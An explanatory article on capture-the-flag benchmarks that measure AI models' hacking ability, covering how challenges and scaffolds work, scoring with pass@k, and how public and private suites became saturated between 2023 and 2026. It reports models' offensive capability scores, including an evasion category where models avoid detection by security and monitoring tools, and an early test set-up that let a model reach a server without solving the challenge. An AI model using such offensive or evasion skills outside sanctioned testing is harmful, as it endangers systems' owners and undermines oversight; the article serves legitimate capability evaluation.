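# Saturation of capture-the-flag tests of AI hacking ability

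## How a capture-the-flag test of an AI system works

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle with one checkable answer. Its author hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, file or server, and the solver wins by recovering it. People have used these puzzles for competitions, teaching and recruiting for about three decades. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have also used them to test whether AI systems can attack computers. They give a language model a fixed set of challenges, called a suite, and count the flags it recovers. Between 2023 and 2026, the best models went from failing most of these challenges to solving nearly all of them. Many suites are now saturated, meaning that their scores no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

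### Competitions and categories

The format comes from DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Better Internet for Kids, an EU website, dates the first competition there to 1996, while *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gives 1993, the year the conference began. Contests take two main forms. In attack-defence games, teams protect their own services while breaking into their rivals'. In jeopardy games, named after the quiz show, organisers publish a board of separate challenges worth different numbers of points. Builders of AI tests have mostly used jeopardy challenges because each one stands alone and needs no opponent. They also had many to choose from. ENISA (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, had data on 879 public events when it studied the competitions.

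Most challenges belong to one of five categories. Web challenges present a site with a flaw that lets a visitor reach data or functions meant for someone else. In cryptography challenges, the flag is protected by badly designed or badly applied encryption, and the solver exploits the mistake. Reverse engineering challenges provide a compiled program without its source code, and the solver has to work out what it does. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", requires the solver to make a running program misbehave, often by corrupting its memory, to gain access or control. Forensics challenges simulate an investigation, with the evidence in a damaged file, a memory dump or a record of network traffic. Organisers label the remaining challenges "miscellaneous".

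CTF challenges lean towards technical skills. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021) analysed 15,963 written solutions and found that cryptography and network security were prominent, while human aspects, such as tricking people into giving access, hardly featured. A CTF score therefore reflects little of the ability to hack by manipulating people.

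### One challenge from prompt to flag

For example, an invented cryptography challenge for beginners, "Grandmother's biscuits", has this description: "Grandmother locked away her secret ingredient with Caesar's favourite trick. Flags look like `flag{...}`." It comes with one file, `recipe.txt`, which contains the line `iodj{dgg_pruh_exwwhu}`.

At the start of a test run, the testing software builds a prompt from the challenge's name, category, description and list of files. The standard prompt that Shao and colleagues wrote also describes the model as a skilled security professional, gives the format of the flag and lists the installed tools. The correct flag is stored in the same data file as the description, but the software does not show it to the model.

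The software then starts a container, a sealed-off Linux system that runs inside a larger machine and that testers can delete afterwards. Isolation matters because some commands a solver needs could irreversibly damage a real system, as *InterCode* (2023), the framework behind one of the earliest AI suites, points out. If the challenge involves a server, the server runs in its own container, which the model can reach only over a private network. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) adopted that separation after an early version let the model enter the server directly, without solving anything. In its worked example, it also puts a dummy flag in the copy of the server's code that the model can read, and the real flag only on the server. The model can then find the vulnerability by reading the code, but it still needs a working exploit to get the real flag.

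A language model only produces text, so software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. Scaffolds provide different tools. *InterCode*'s CTF environment, according to *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), has two basic functions, one to run a command and one to submit a flag. Shao and colleagues added tools for creating files, for translating compiled programs back into readable code, and for giving up. In the main Cybench scaffold, the model answers in a fixed format with a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought about the next move, a log of past commands, and either one command or a final answer. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the model's memory, and prompts the model for its next response.

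In the biscuit example, the first command might list the directory and the second print the file. Suppose the model then tries to decode the line as a common text encoding and gets gibberish. That output goes back into its memory too. On the next step, it may match `iodj{` to `flag{` with each letter moved three places forward in the alphabet. It writes a line of Python that moves each letter back by three, and the container returns `flag{add_more_butter}`. The model submits this string, and a program compares it with the stored answer, finds a match and records a success.

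*InterCode*'s environment lets the model try again after a wrong answer, whereas in Cybench any submitted answer ends the run. Cybench's checker also looks for the flag in the output of each command, so a model that makes the server print the flag gets credit without submitting it. A run that never reaches a flag stops when the model gives up or hits a limit on steps (15 in the main Cybench experiments), time, or the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt (its token budget).

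Harder challenges have the same structure but take more steps to solve. One in Cybench presents a login page that requires several one-time passwords. The solver has to spot login details left exposed in the code, find a programming error in how the page checks the passwords, and combine the two in a working exploit.

### Why testers chose the format

Scoring takes almost no effort, because a computer only has to compare the model's answer with the flag, and testers will agree on whether they match. Other tests of dangerous knowledge take far more work. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests whether models can write laboratory protocols, it has language models grade the answers on a ten-point scale and then checks selected protocols in a real laboratory, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model is very unlikely to guess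 a long random-looking flag, whereas a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Shao and colleagues add that CTF challenges measure what a model can carry out, while multiple-choice tests measure what it knows.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that checking only the flag doesn't show how the model got it. Scoring is also all or nothing, so a model that found the vulnerability but got the last command wrong scores the same as one that understood nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with subtasks, a series of smaller questions ("Which file contains the account credentials?") that ends with the flag and allows partial credit. The main result for most suites is still the number of flags captured.

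Capture-the-flag challenges appealed to governments because the solver must actually find and exploit a vulnerability, but on a small scale and inside a container, so nobody outside is harmed. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already used the format to test machines. In its *Cyber Grand Challenge* in August 2016, seven automated systems attacked and defended against one another over 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. When language models arrived, officials needed something similar. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2023 US executive order on AI urged more work on benchmarks to quantify cyber risk, and AISI says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of what advanced AI could do. AI companies have a further reason to use such tests, because frameworks such as OpenAI's, which sets out how the company prepares for severe risks, depend on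 some measure of how capable a model is at hacking.

The test also requires the model to attempt the challenge, since a refusal doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. Shao and colleagues saw no refusals on ethical grounds, and Zhang and colleagues saw only a few once their prompt made clear that the exercise was a security assessment.

### The main suites

Three public suites recur throughout the literature, each drawn from human competitions.

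| Suite | Challenges | Origin | Level of the competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a practice platform organised by Carnegie Mellon University | High school |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, New York University's annual contest, 2017 to 2023 | University |
| Cybench | 40 | HackTheBox (17), SekaiCTF (12), Glacier (9) and HKCert (2), 2022 to 2024 | Professional |

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues collected and checked the InterCode-CTF challenges by hand for *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023). Shao and colleagues started with more than 560 CSAW challenges and kept the 200 they could validate, since old challenges often depend on software versions that are no longer available. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests so that fewer of the solutions would be in the models' training data.

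The suites also weight the categories differently. Cryptography accounts for 16 of Cybench's 40 challenges and binary exploitation for 2. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges, with 52 in cryptography and 39 in binary exploitation. A model that is good at mathematics but bad at breaking programs would do better on Cybench than on NYU CTF Bench, and a reader could not tell why from the overall scores.

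AISI runs its own suite of separate CTF challenges. The suite is distinct from its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps. AISI does not publish the details of high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse. This makes the suite harder for outsiders to scrutinise, but it also makes it less likely that a model has memorised the tasks.

### Grading difficulty

Contest organisers grade challenges by points. At CSAW, the challenge writers use their judgement to assign each challenge between 1 and 500 points in advance. Points from different contests cannot be compared, so testers looked for scales that work better across contests.

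The coarsest measure of difficulty is the one in the table. AISI and OpenAI both sorted challenges by whether the contest was meant for high school students, university students or professionals. Every challenge in a contest gets the same label, even though some are much harder than others. For eleven of Cybench's forty "professional-level" challenges, the first human team to find a solution took eleven minutes or less, and the fastest took two.

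AISI now grades the tasks in its own suite by the skill and experience a person would need. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the four tiers as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. The tiers measure training, which need not match the time a task takes, because a specialist may finish in twenty minutes a task that a novice would never finish.

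Zhang and colleagues measured a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first team in the original contest took to solve it. First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Solve times also allow a rough comparison between suites. The InterCode-CTF challenges took the people who assembled them an average of 3.5 minutes each. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one of the NYU challenges with the highest difficulty rating was about as hard as a Cybench challenge with a first solve time of 45 minutes.

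First solve times are less reliable than they look. Two of the contests, SekaiCTF and Glacier, announced first solves automatically. HackTheBox did not, so the researchers used the earliest timestamp among the eight teams that solved every challenge, which leaves out any faster team that failed a different challenge. For one HKCert challenge, they found a first solve announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event, assumed the challenge had been released in a second wave at 4 hours, and recorded 52 minutes. First solve times are also measured from when a challenge becomes available, even if no one has opened it yet, until the fastest of several hundred or several thousand teams solves it. They are therefore poor estimates of how long an ordinary professional would need. They work better for ranking challenges, since harder ones mostly have longer times.

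### Solve rate and pass@k

The solve rate is the share of challenges for which a model submitted the correct flag. A model's output varies from run to run, and it may solve a challenge that it failed earlier, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a challenge succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

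pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 41% in five attempts, about 72% in twelve and about 96% in thirty.

The formula applies to a single challenge, not to a suite's average score. A model could score 10% on two suites with single attempts and get very different scores with twelve. If it has a 10% chance of solving each challenge in the first suite, twelve attempts raise its score to about 72%. In the second suite, it might always solve a tenth of the challenges and never solve the rest, so its score would stay at 10%. Real suites fall somewhere between, so nobody can convert a published pass@12 into a pass@1 without the results for each challenge.

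Published scores use different values of k, which can distort comparisons. Epoch AI gathered results from many developers and found that AISI's challenges and Cybench were scored by pass@1, one of Anthropic's tests by pass@8, and OpenAI's CTF set by pass@12, calculated from sixteen attempts. Shao and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the model solved it at least once in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues allowed a single attempt when they compared models, and took the best of three when they compared scaffolds. If a model succeeds once in sixteen attempts at a challenge, its estimated pass@1 is about 6%, but the standard estimate of its pass@12 is 75%, because 75% of the possible groups of twelve attempts include the successful one.

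AISI normally runs each task ten times for each model and reports the average success rate at each difficulty level. Averaging repeated runs makes the pass@1 score more precise without inflating it, so the result should not be read as a pass@10.

### When a suite is full

A suite is saturated when scores are so close to its effective maximum that they no longer separate models or track progress. This maximum is often below 100% because even a perfect hacker would fail some challenges, which lack a necessary file, depend on a server that no longer works, or have a wrong answer in the answer key. Other challenges have descriptions so vague that success depends partly on chance, so scores near the top vary for reasons unrelated to ability. Epoch AI therefore considers a benchmark functionally saturated once such faults account for the remaining gap to 100%.

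InterCode-CTF's makers checked all 100 challenges by hand, but *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out some of them as unsolvable, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes 10 as erroneous. If those ten cannot be solved, the highest possible score on the full suite is 90%. A model that solves 85 challenges then scores 85% on the full suite and 94% with the ten excluded. A reader who sees only the lower figure will think the model could solve 15 more challenges, when only five of those are solvable.

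Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by writing a solution script for every Cybench challenge and running it automatically to confirm that it still produced the flag. These scripts show that a solution exists, but not that the description gives a solver enough information to find it. Inadequate descriptions also occur outside CTF suites. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software, were too unspecific to identify the intended flaw. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% as the highest achievable score, and suspects that the true maximum is lower still.

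## From failure to full marks on public challenge collections

InterCode-CTF was the first of the three public suites to become saturated. Published scores rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024, with 29% and 72% in between. These scores are harder to compare because some challenges were faulty and testers did not all count the same set.

### InterCode-CTF

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues released the suite in August 2023. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, solved 40 of the 100 challenges with ten turns for each. Seven months later, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a lower score for Google's Gemini 1.0. Talor Abramovich and colleagues then reached 72% with EnIGMA, a scaffold that lets a model operate interactive programs. In December 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*,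 which also gives the earlier results.

| Published | Model or scaffold | Challenges counted | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 in InterCode's own scaffold | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind | 81 | 24 | 29% |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning, in Palisade's scaffold (up to five attempts) | 85 | 81 | 95% |

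Palisade left out fifteen challenges. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required looking at an image, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. The image challenges were not broken, so Palisade probably left them out because its scaffold passed only text to the model. Palisade says DeepMind dropped the same fifteen and seven more. That would leave 78 challenges rather than the 81 in DeepMind's score, so one of the counts must be wrong.

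The gap between the last two results shrinks when both are scored on the same challenges. If Palisade's system had failed all fifteen missing challenges, it would have scored 81% on the full suite, nine points above EnIGMA. If all of EnIGMA's 72 successes fall within Palisade's 85 challenges, EnIGMA scored 85% on those, ten points below Palisade. Either way, the improvement is less than half the 23-point difference between the published percentages.

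*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* also includes a rerun of GPT-4 in a scaffold close to the original. The model solved 40 of the 85 challenges (47%) with one attempt at each, and 53 (62%) with ten. This June 2023 model scored 22 points above its published result because the challenge list was shorter and it had more attempts. Newer models alone did not close the rest of the gap. In the same basic scaffold with single attempts, o1-preview solved 49 challenges and GPT-4o solved 26, fewer than GPT-4. Palisade raised the total to 81 mostly by improving the scaffold and allowing repeated attempts, though it suspected that the models had seen some of the challenges in training.

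In 2023 GPT-4 solved 20 of 33 challenges in general skills, picoCTF's category for basics such as using the command line. It solved 7 of 15 in forensics, 7 of 27 in reverse engineering, 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 in binary exploitation. It also solved both web challenges, but two is too small a sample to conclude much from. Palisade's system solved every general skills challenge and missed only four in other categories: two in forensics, one in reverse engineering and one in cryptography. It solved the only binary exploitation challenge it was given, as the other three were among the fifteen that Palisade left out. InterCode-CTF was therefore saturated without providing much evidence of whether models could break running programs.

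### Cybench

Scores on Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues released on 19 August 2024, started much lower. The team gave eight models one attempt at each of the 40 challenges, without hints. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 (17.5%). GPT-4o solved 5, Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview solved 4 each, and Llama 3 70B came last with 2.

A challenge's first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it, predicted these results well. Zhang and colleagues found that no model solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Between them, the models solved eight of the eleven challenges at or below that mark. The models' scores imply that all eight models together succeeded in 31 of their 88 attempts at those eleven challenges and in none of their 232 attempts at the other 29. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest human team 136 times as long as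 the hardest one that any model solved.

Hints in the form of subtasks helped the models only a little. With them, GPT-4o also solved the login page with one-time passwords, which has a recorded first solve time of 52 minutes, though that figure rests on a guess about when the organisers released the challenge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from seven challenges to six. The hardest challenge, a cryptography problem called Robust CBC, needs several insights, and no model finished it even with a subtask that named the right technique. According to the challenge-by-challenge results of Zhang and colleagues, none of the eight models earned even partial credit on SOP, a reverse engineering challenge.

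The later Cybench results come from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models. Anthropic gave its models a code editor, several terminal sessions and a Linux system with standard security tools, and usually ran each challenge thirty times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an average success rate per attempt of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and 82% for Opus 4.5, released in November. The rise from 17.5% to 60% in about a year reflects both better models and a different set-up, since Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after fifteen steps.

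Anthropic has since published different scores for some of the same models. The table gives the pass@1 figures from each round of cards.

| Model | November 2025 card (39 challenges) | February 2026 cards (37 challenges) | April 2026 card (35 challenges, corrected grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
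| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 |

The February figures are easy to confuse with the April ones because both include scores of 100%. In February, Anthropic reported a pass@1 of 0.93 and a pass@30 of 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 gives a pass@1 of 0.90 and the same pass@30. The 100% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April is a pass@1 score. This is a much stronger result, because the model succeeded in all ten of its attempts at each of the 35 challenges. The April scores for the older models come from a chart in the same card, and *Section 3*, a summary of its chapter on hacking, gives the values.

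Opus 4.5 has three different scores on nominally the same test. A score of 0.82 on 39 challenges means it solved about 32 per run, and 0.79 on 37 means about 29. If the 37 were all among the 39, dropping two challenges could remove at most two successes, so chance or some change in the testing must account for the rest of the decline. In April the number solved rose to about 31, even though the set had shrunk again. Anthropic explained that its grading software had marked successful submissions as incorrect.

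The correction means that models saturated Cybench earlier than the original scores suggested. The February figures put Opus 4.6 seven points below full marks, a gap that Mythos Preview appeared to close in April. The corrected figures give Opus 4.6 full marks, and much of the apparent gap came from the grading. Its corrected score of 1.00 is a rounded average over 1,050 attempts, so it could include up to five failures, too few to distinguish it from Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described the suite as saturated in February, before it published the corrected scores.

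No figure in the table covers all 40 challenges. Anthropic left out one challenge in November, three in February and five in April without naming them, citing infrastructure problems and, in the earlier cards, time constraints. The omissions hardly matter if these challenges were typical of the suite, but they may have been harder than average if they were the ones that need the most complicated servers. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it was tested on, so it would score 87.5% on the full suite even if it failed the other five.

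### NYU CTF Bench and OpenAI's own collection

The record for NYU CTF Bench is patchier. When Shao and colleagues published it in June 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than half of its 200 challenges. In their comparison with the people who had entered the original contests, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals. The 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, so the model may have memorised solutions to the older challenges.

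Wizwand's online leaderboard *Capture The Flag on NYU CTF Bench full 200-challenge* lists ten results from April 2026, ranging from 5 to 118 challenges solved. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first, with a solve rate of 59%. The second-place entry solved 104 challenges and the third only 54. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 solved between 79% and 89% of Cybench, even though Cybench draws on contests for professionals and NYU CTF Bench on contests for students.

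This reversal probably has several causes. Opus 4.5 may have had fewer attempts or a smaller token budget on the NYU suite than Anthropic gave it on Cybench. Some of the NYU challenges are old and may no longer work properly, despite checks by Shao and colleagues. Professional contests also include easy challenges, as Cybench's first solve times show. The 59% is best read as a minimum for what AI could do in April 2026, because Anthropic had released stronger models than Opus 4.5 by then.

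OpenAI also reports results on university-level challenges, but from its own collection, which it describes as more than 100 curated, publicly available challenges. It does not name the contests or suites they came from, so these scores cannot substitute for scores on NYU CTF Bench. An in-house expert sorted the challenges into high school, university and professional levels. OpenAI required every university and professional challenge to involve at least two linked steps of exploitation and to have no solution that a model could copy from a textbook. This filter removes easy challenges, so it should make the scores lower than they would be on an unfiltered suite.

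The next table shows the share of challenges that each of four OpenAI models solved with twelve attempts per challenge. OpenAI published the results in the first two rows alongside o1, and those in the other two alongside o3 and o4-mini.

| Model | Released | High school | University | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
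| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

In the four months between o1 and o3, the professional score rose from 13% to 59% and the university score from 13% to 68%. OpenAI attributed the gains to better tool use and a greater ability to benefit from long runs. It turned off web browsing for the published scores because a model with a browser could look up the answers. Despite the gains, OpenAI judged that neither o3 nor o4-mini did well enough on the professional challenges to count as high risk under its safety framework.

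OpenAI's published scores did not keep rising smoothly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's capture-the-flag score went from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The 27% is less than half of what o3 had scored on professional challenges in April. GPT-5 is unlikely to have been that much worse at hacking than an older OpenAI model, so OpenAI had probably changed the challenges or how it ran them. The rise from 27% to 76% may well reflect a real improvement, but it can't be treated as a continuation of the o1 and o3 series. OpenAI's models had not reached a ceiling at the professional level on either series by November 2025.

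### Which challenges held out

Difficulty predicts the order in which models solved challenges better than category does. In OpenAI's results, no model did better on a harder level than on an easier one. On Cybench in 2024, every challenge that a model solved unaided had a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, though all eight models failed three other challenges in that range. Cryptography challenges had first solve times both above and below 11 minutes.

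Results still differed somewhat between categories in February 2026. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on a set that combined Cybench with challenges it had developed with outside experts, which were meant to be substantially harder than public ones. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in thirty attempts. Anthropic reported that each model solved all 13 web challenges, all 6 in reverse engineering and all 5 network challenges, which involve several connected machines, but 16 of 18 in cryptography and 5 of 7 in binary exploitation. Both models solved every Cybench challenge in the set, so the four that each failed must have been among Anthropic's additions.

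The two failures in cryptography may reflect difficulty more than the subject. Anthropic rated 14 of the challenges in these categories as hard, meaning they would take one person more than four hours, and 9 of the 14 were in cryptography. Binary exploitation and web had only two hard challenges each, and Opus 4.6 solved every web challenge. Difficulty is therefore a less convincing explanation for the failures in binary exploitation, although seven challenges are too few to be sure.

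The public suites provide little evidence about binary exploitation. InterCode-CTF had one usable challenge of this kind when it became saturated, and Cybench has two. NYU CTF Bench has 39, and it is also the suite with no published score near the maximum. Binary exploitation can't fully explain that, because even if Opus 4.5 had failed all 39, its 118 successes would have been only 73% of the remaining 161 challenges.

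### How long each suite lasted

| Suite | Published | Best score at release | Reached its ceiling | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | August 2023 | 40% | December 2024 | 16 months |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | February 2026 | about 18 months |
| NYU CTF Bench | June 2024 | under 50% | not by April 2026 (best listed score 59%) | at least 22 months |

Cybench includes much harder challenges than InterCode-CTF, some of which took the fastest human teams hours rather than minutes, yet it lasted only about two months longer before saturation. Zhang and colleagues had intended Cybench to remain relevant for years, partly by adding new challenges.

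These lifetimes depend on when someone ran a good test and on what counts as saturation. Palisade found that its system still solved 79 of 85 InterCode-CTF challenges when it relied entirely on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model available about a year after the suite's release could therefore solve nearly all of it, four months before anyone showed this. Palisade also counted a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, whereas the Cybench date depends on success in nearly every attempt. Under Palisade's more lenient rule, Opus 4.5 might have saturated Cybench in November 2025, 15 months after its release, which would give the harder suite the shorter lifetime.

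NYU CTF Bench lasted longer, but this is only weak evidence that its challenges are harder. Anthropic chose Cybench for the public part of its tests and OpenAI built its own collection, so the companies with the strongest models had less reason to improve their scores on NYU CTF Bench.

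## Expert-level challenges and how long they lasted

By late 2025 the public suites were becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, and those models might have seen some of the answers in training. Evaluators therefore commissioned harder challenges and kept them private.

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, had specialists write "Atomic Challenges" that each test one skill. It designs them to avoid any overlap with public sets and doesn't release them, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built the advanced part of its own suite with Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security. These tasks cover reverse engineering, exploits for several kinds of memory flaw, attacks on encryption, and unpacking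 disguised malware. The whole suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026.

### What makes a challenge expert-level

AISI's expert tier is for tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. The boundaries of the lower tiers are approximate. AISI earlier put the apprentice level at less than a year, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts apprentice tasks at roughly one to three years and practitioner tasks at three to ten.

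Irregular describes its hard challenges as requiring the solver to combine several vulnerabilities, work out an undocumented network protocol, or break an encryption scheme invented for the challenge. In the last two cases, the solver can't look up a known attack or rely on a standard tool, and has to learn how the system behaves before attacking it. The challenges are still puzzles, because the solver can count on there being a flaw that will produce a flag when exploited.

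### AISI's tiers over time

The best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and in about half in 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025.

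Models then quickly saturated the lower tiers. The Decoder reports that every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks. AISI compared models on 70 tasks from the suite and found that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months earlier. Only 8 of those tasks were expert-level, so the comparison is weak evidence about the top tier.

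By spring 2026, only the expert tier still separated the strongest models. The table shows their average success rates, with margins of error in percentage points where OpenAI published them.

| Model | AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI on GPT-5.5, via The Decoder | OpenAI on GPT-5.6, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 48.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 52.4% | – |
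| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | – | 68.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 71.4% | 85.0% ± 11.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 95.0% ± 9.8 |

AISI ran all of these tests, including the ones that OpenAI reported. Two of the models have more than one score, and the size of the tier helps to explain why. OpenAI also published the share of expert tasks that each model solved at least once in five attempts, which was 90.5% ± 12.9 for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% ± 19.8 for GPT-5.4. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n tasks is

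1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

If the tier had 21 tasks, solving 19 would give 90.5% ± 12.9, and solving 15 would give 71.4% ± 19.8. Both match the published figures to the last digit, so the tier almost certainly had 21 tasks. With five attempts at each, a model's average score is based on 105 attempts.

On that basis, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 times when it scored 68.6%, and about 77 times when it scored 73%. Rerunning the attempts could easily produce a difference of five successes, and so could adding, removing or repairing a single task. A change of model is a less likely explanation, because the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI later received performed better on AISI's cyber tests than the first.

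GPT-5.5's score rose by the same amount, from 70 successes in OpenAI's account to 75 in AISI's, which moved it from second place to first, ahead of Mythos Preview. The margins, about 16 points, are too wide to tell which of the two is better. The evidence that both are better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is stronger, because the gap is at least 17 successes.

By mid-2026, models had little room left to improve on the expert tier. OpenAI published a score of 95.0% ± 9.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with a tier of 20 tasks. If the margin was calculated in the same way as before, it is the widest possible for that average, which implies that the model solved 19 tasks in every attempt and never solved the other one. If that task is faulty, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the tier's effective maximum a little over a year after the first model completed any expert task.

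In the same results, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, up from 71.4% in the spring. Removing one of the 21 tasks could have raised its score to 75% at most, so something else must have changed, such as the token budget, the scaffold or the tasks themselves. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the mid-2026 results is therefore more informative than its apparent 24-point lead over GPT-5.5's spring score.

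### The virtual-machine challenge

One of AISI's challenges takes an expert all day, but a model can finish it quickly. It is a reverse engineering problem built on a custom virtual machine, a small processor that exists only as software. The designer of such a challenge invents an instruction set, writes the important part of the program in it, and supplies an interpreter that runs it.

Ordinary reverse engineering tools reveal only the interpreter, while the logic that protects the flag looks like meaningless data. The solver first has to study the interpreter to learn what each invented instruction does, then translate the hidden program, usually by writing a new tool. The solver needs this translation to see what the program checks and work out how to satisfy it.

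AISI put the human time for this challenge at about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 recovered the flag more than 65 times as fast, in under 11 minutes, at a cost of $1.73. People probably spend much of their time on a problem like this doing careful, repetitive work, such as listing instructions, writing the translator and correcting mistakes in it. A model that reads and writes code quickly has an especially large advantage in that work, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to hacking in general.

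The result seems repeatable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses the suite to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete, lists the longest task at twelve hours. Six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, even with a low token budget, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

Yet GPT-5.5 failed about 30 of its 105 attempts at expert tasks that spring. Since it was so reliable on the longest tasks, most of those failures must have been on tasks that AISI expects an expert to finish in less than eight hours. So something other than the amount of work made the expert tier difficult for GPT-5.5.

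### Irregular's Atomic Challenges

Scores on Irregular's private challenges rose similarly. Irregular reported that the best models of the day scored near zero on its hard tier until mid-2025, then about 60% by late autumn. It attributed the jump to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Because the challenges are private, contamination probably contributed little.

In 2026 Irregular tested a series of OpenAI models on 22 medium and hard challenges in three areas. Challenges in network attack simulation involve mapping networks and dealing with equipment such as firewalls and file servers. Those in vulnerability research and exploitation cover reverse engineering, reading code for flaws, cryptography and writing exploits. In evasion challenges, the model has to avoid detection by security and monitoring tools.

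The table gives average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and its later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both.

| Area | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier report | GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
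| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

In the later report, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on vulnerability research, fifteen points ahead, but it led by only one point on evasion. Sol's scores had fallen by four to six points between the two reports, so a one-point lead is indistinguishable from no difference. Part of Astra's lead in the other two categories may also be noise, because GPT-5.5 had already scored 100% on network attacks and 92% on vulnerability research.

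Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. The two it never solved must both be evasion challenges, because it never failed in the other two areas. Those two are unlikely to be faulty, because Irregular found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved all 22 at least once. Unless Irregular changed the challenges in the meantime, models still had room to improve at evasion.

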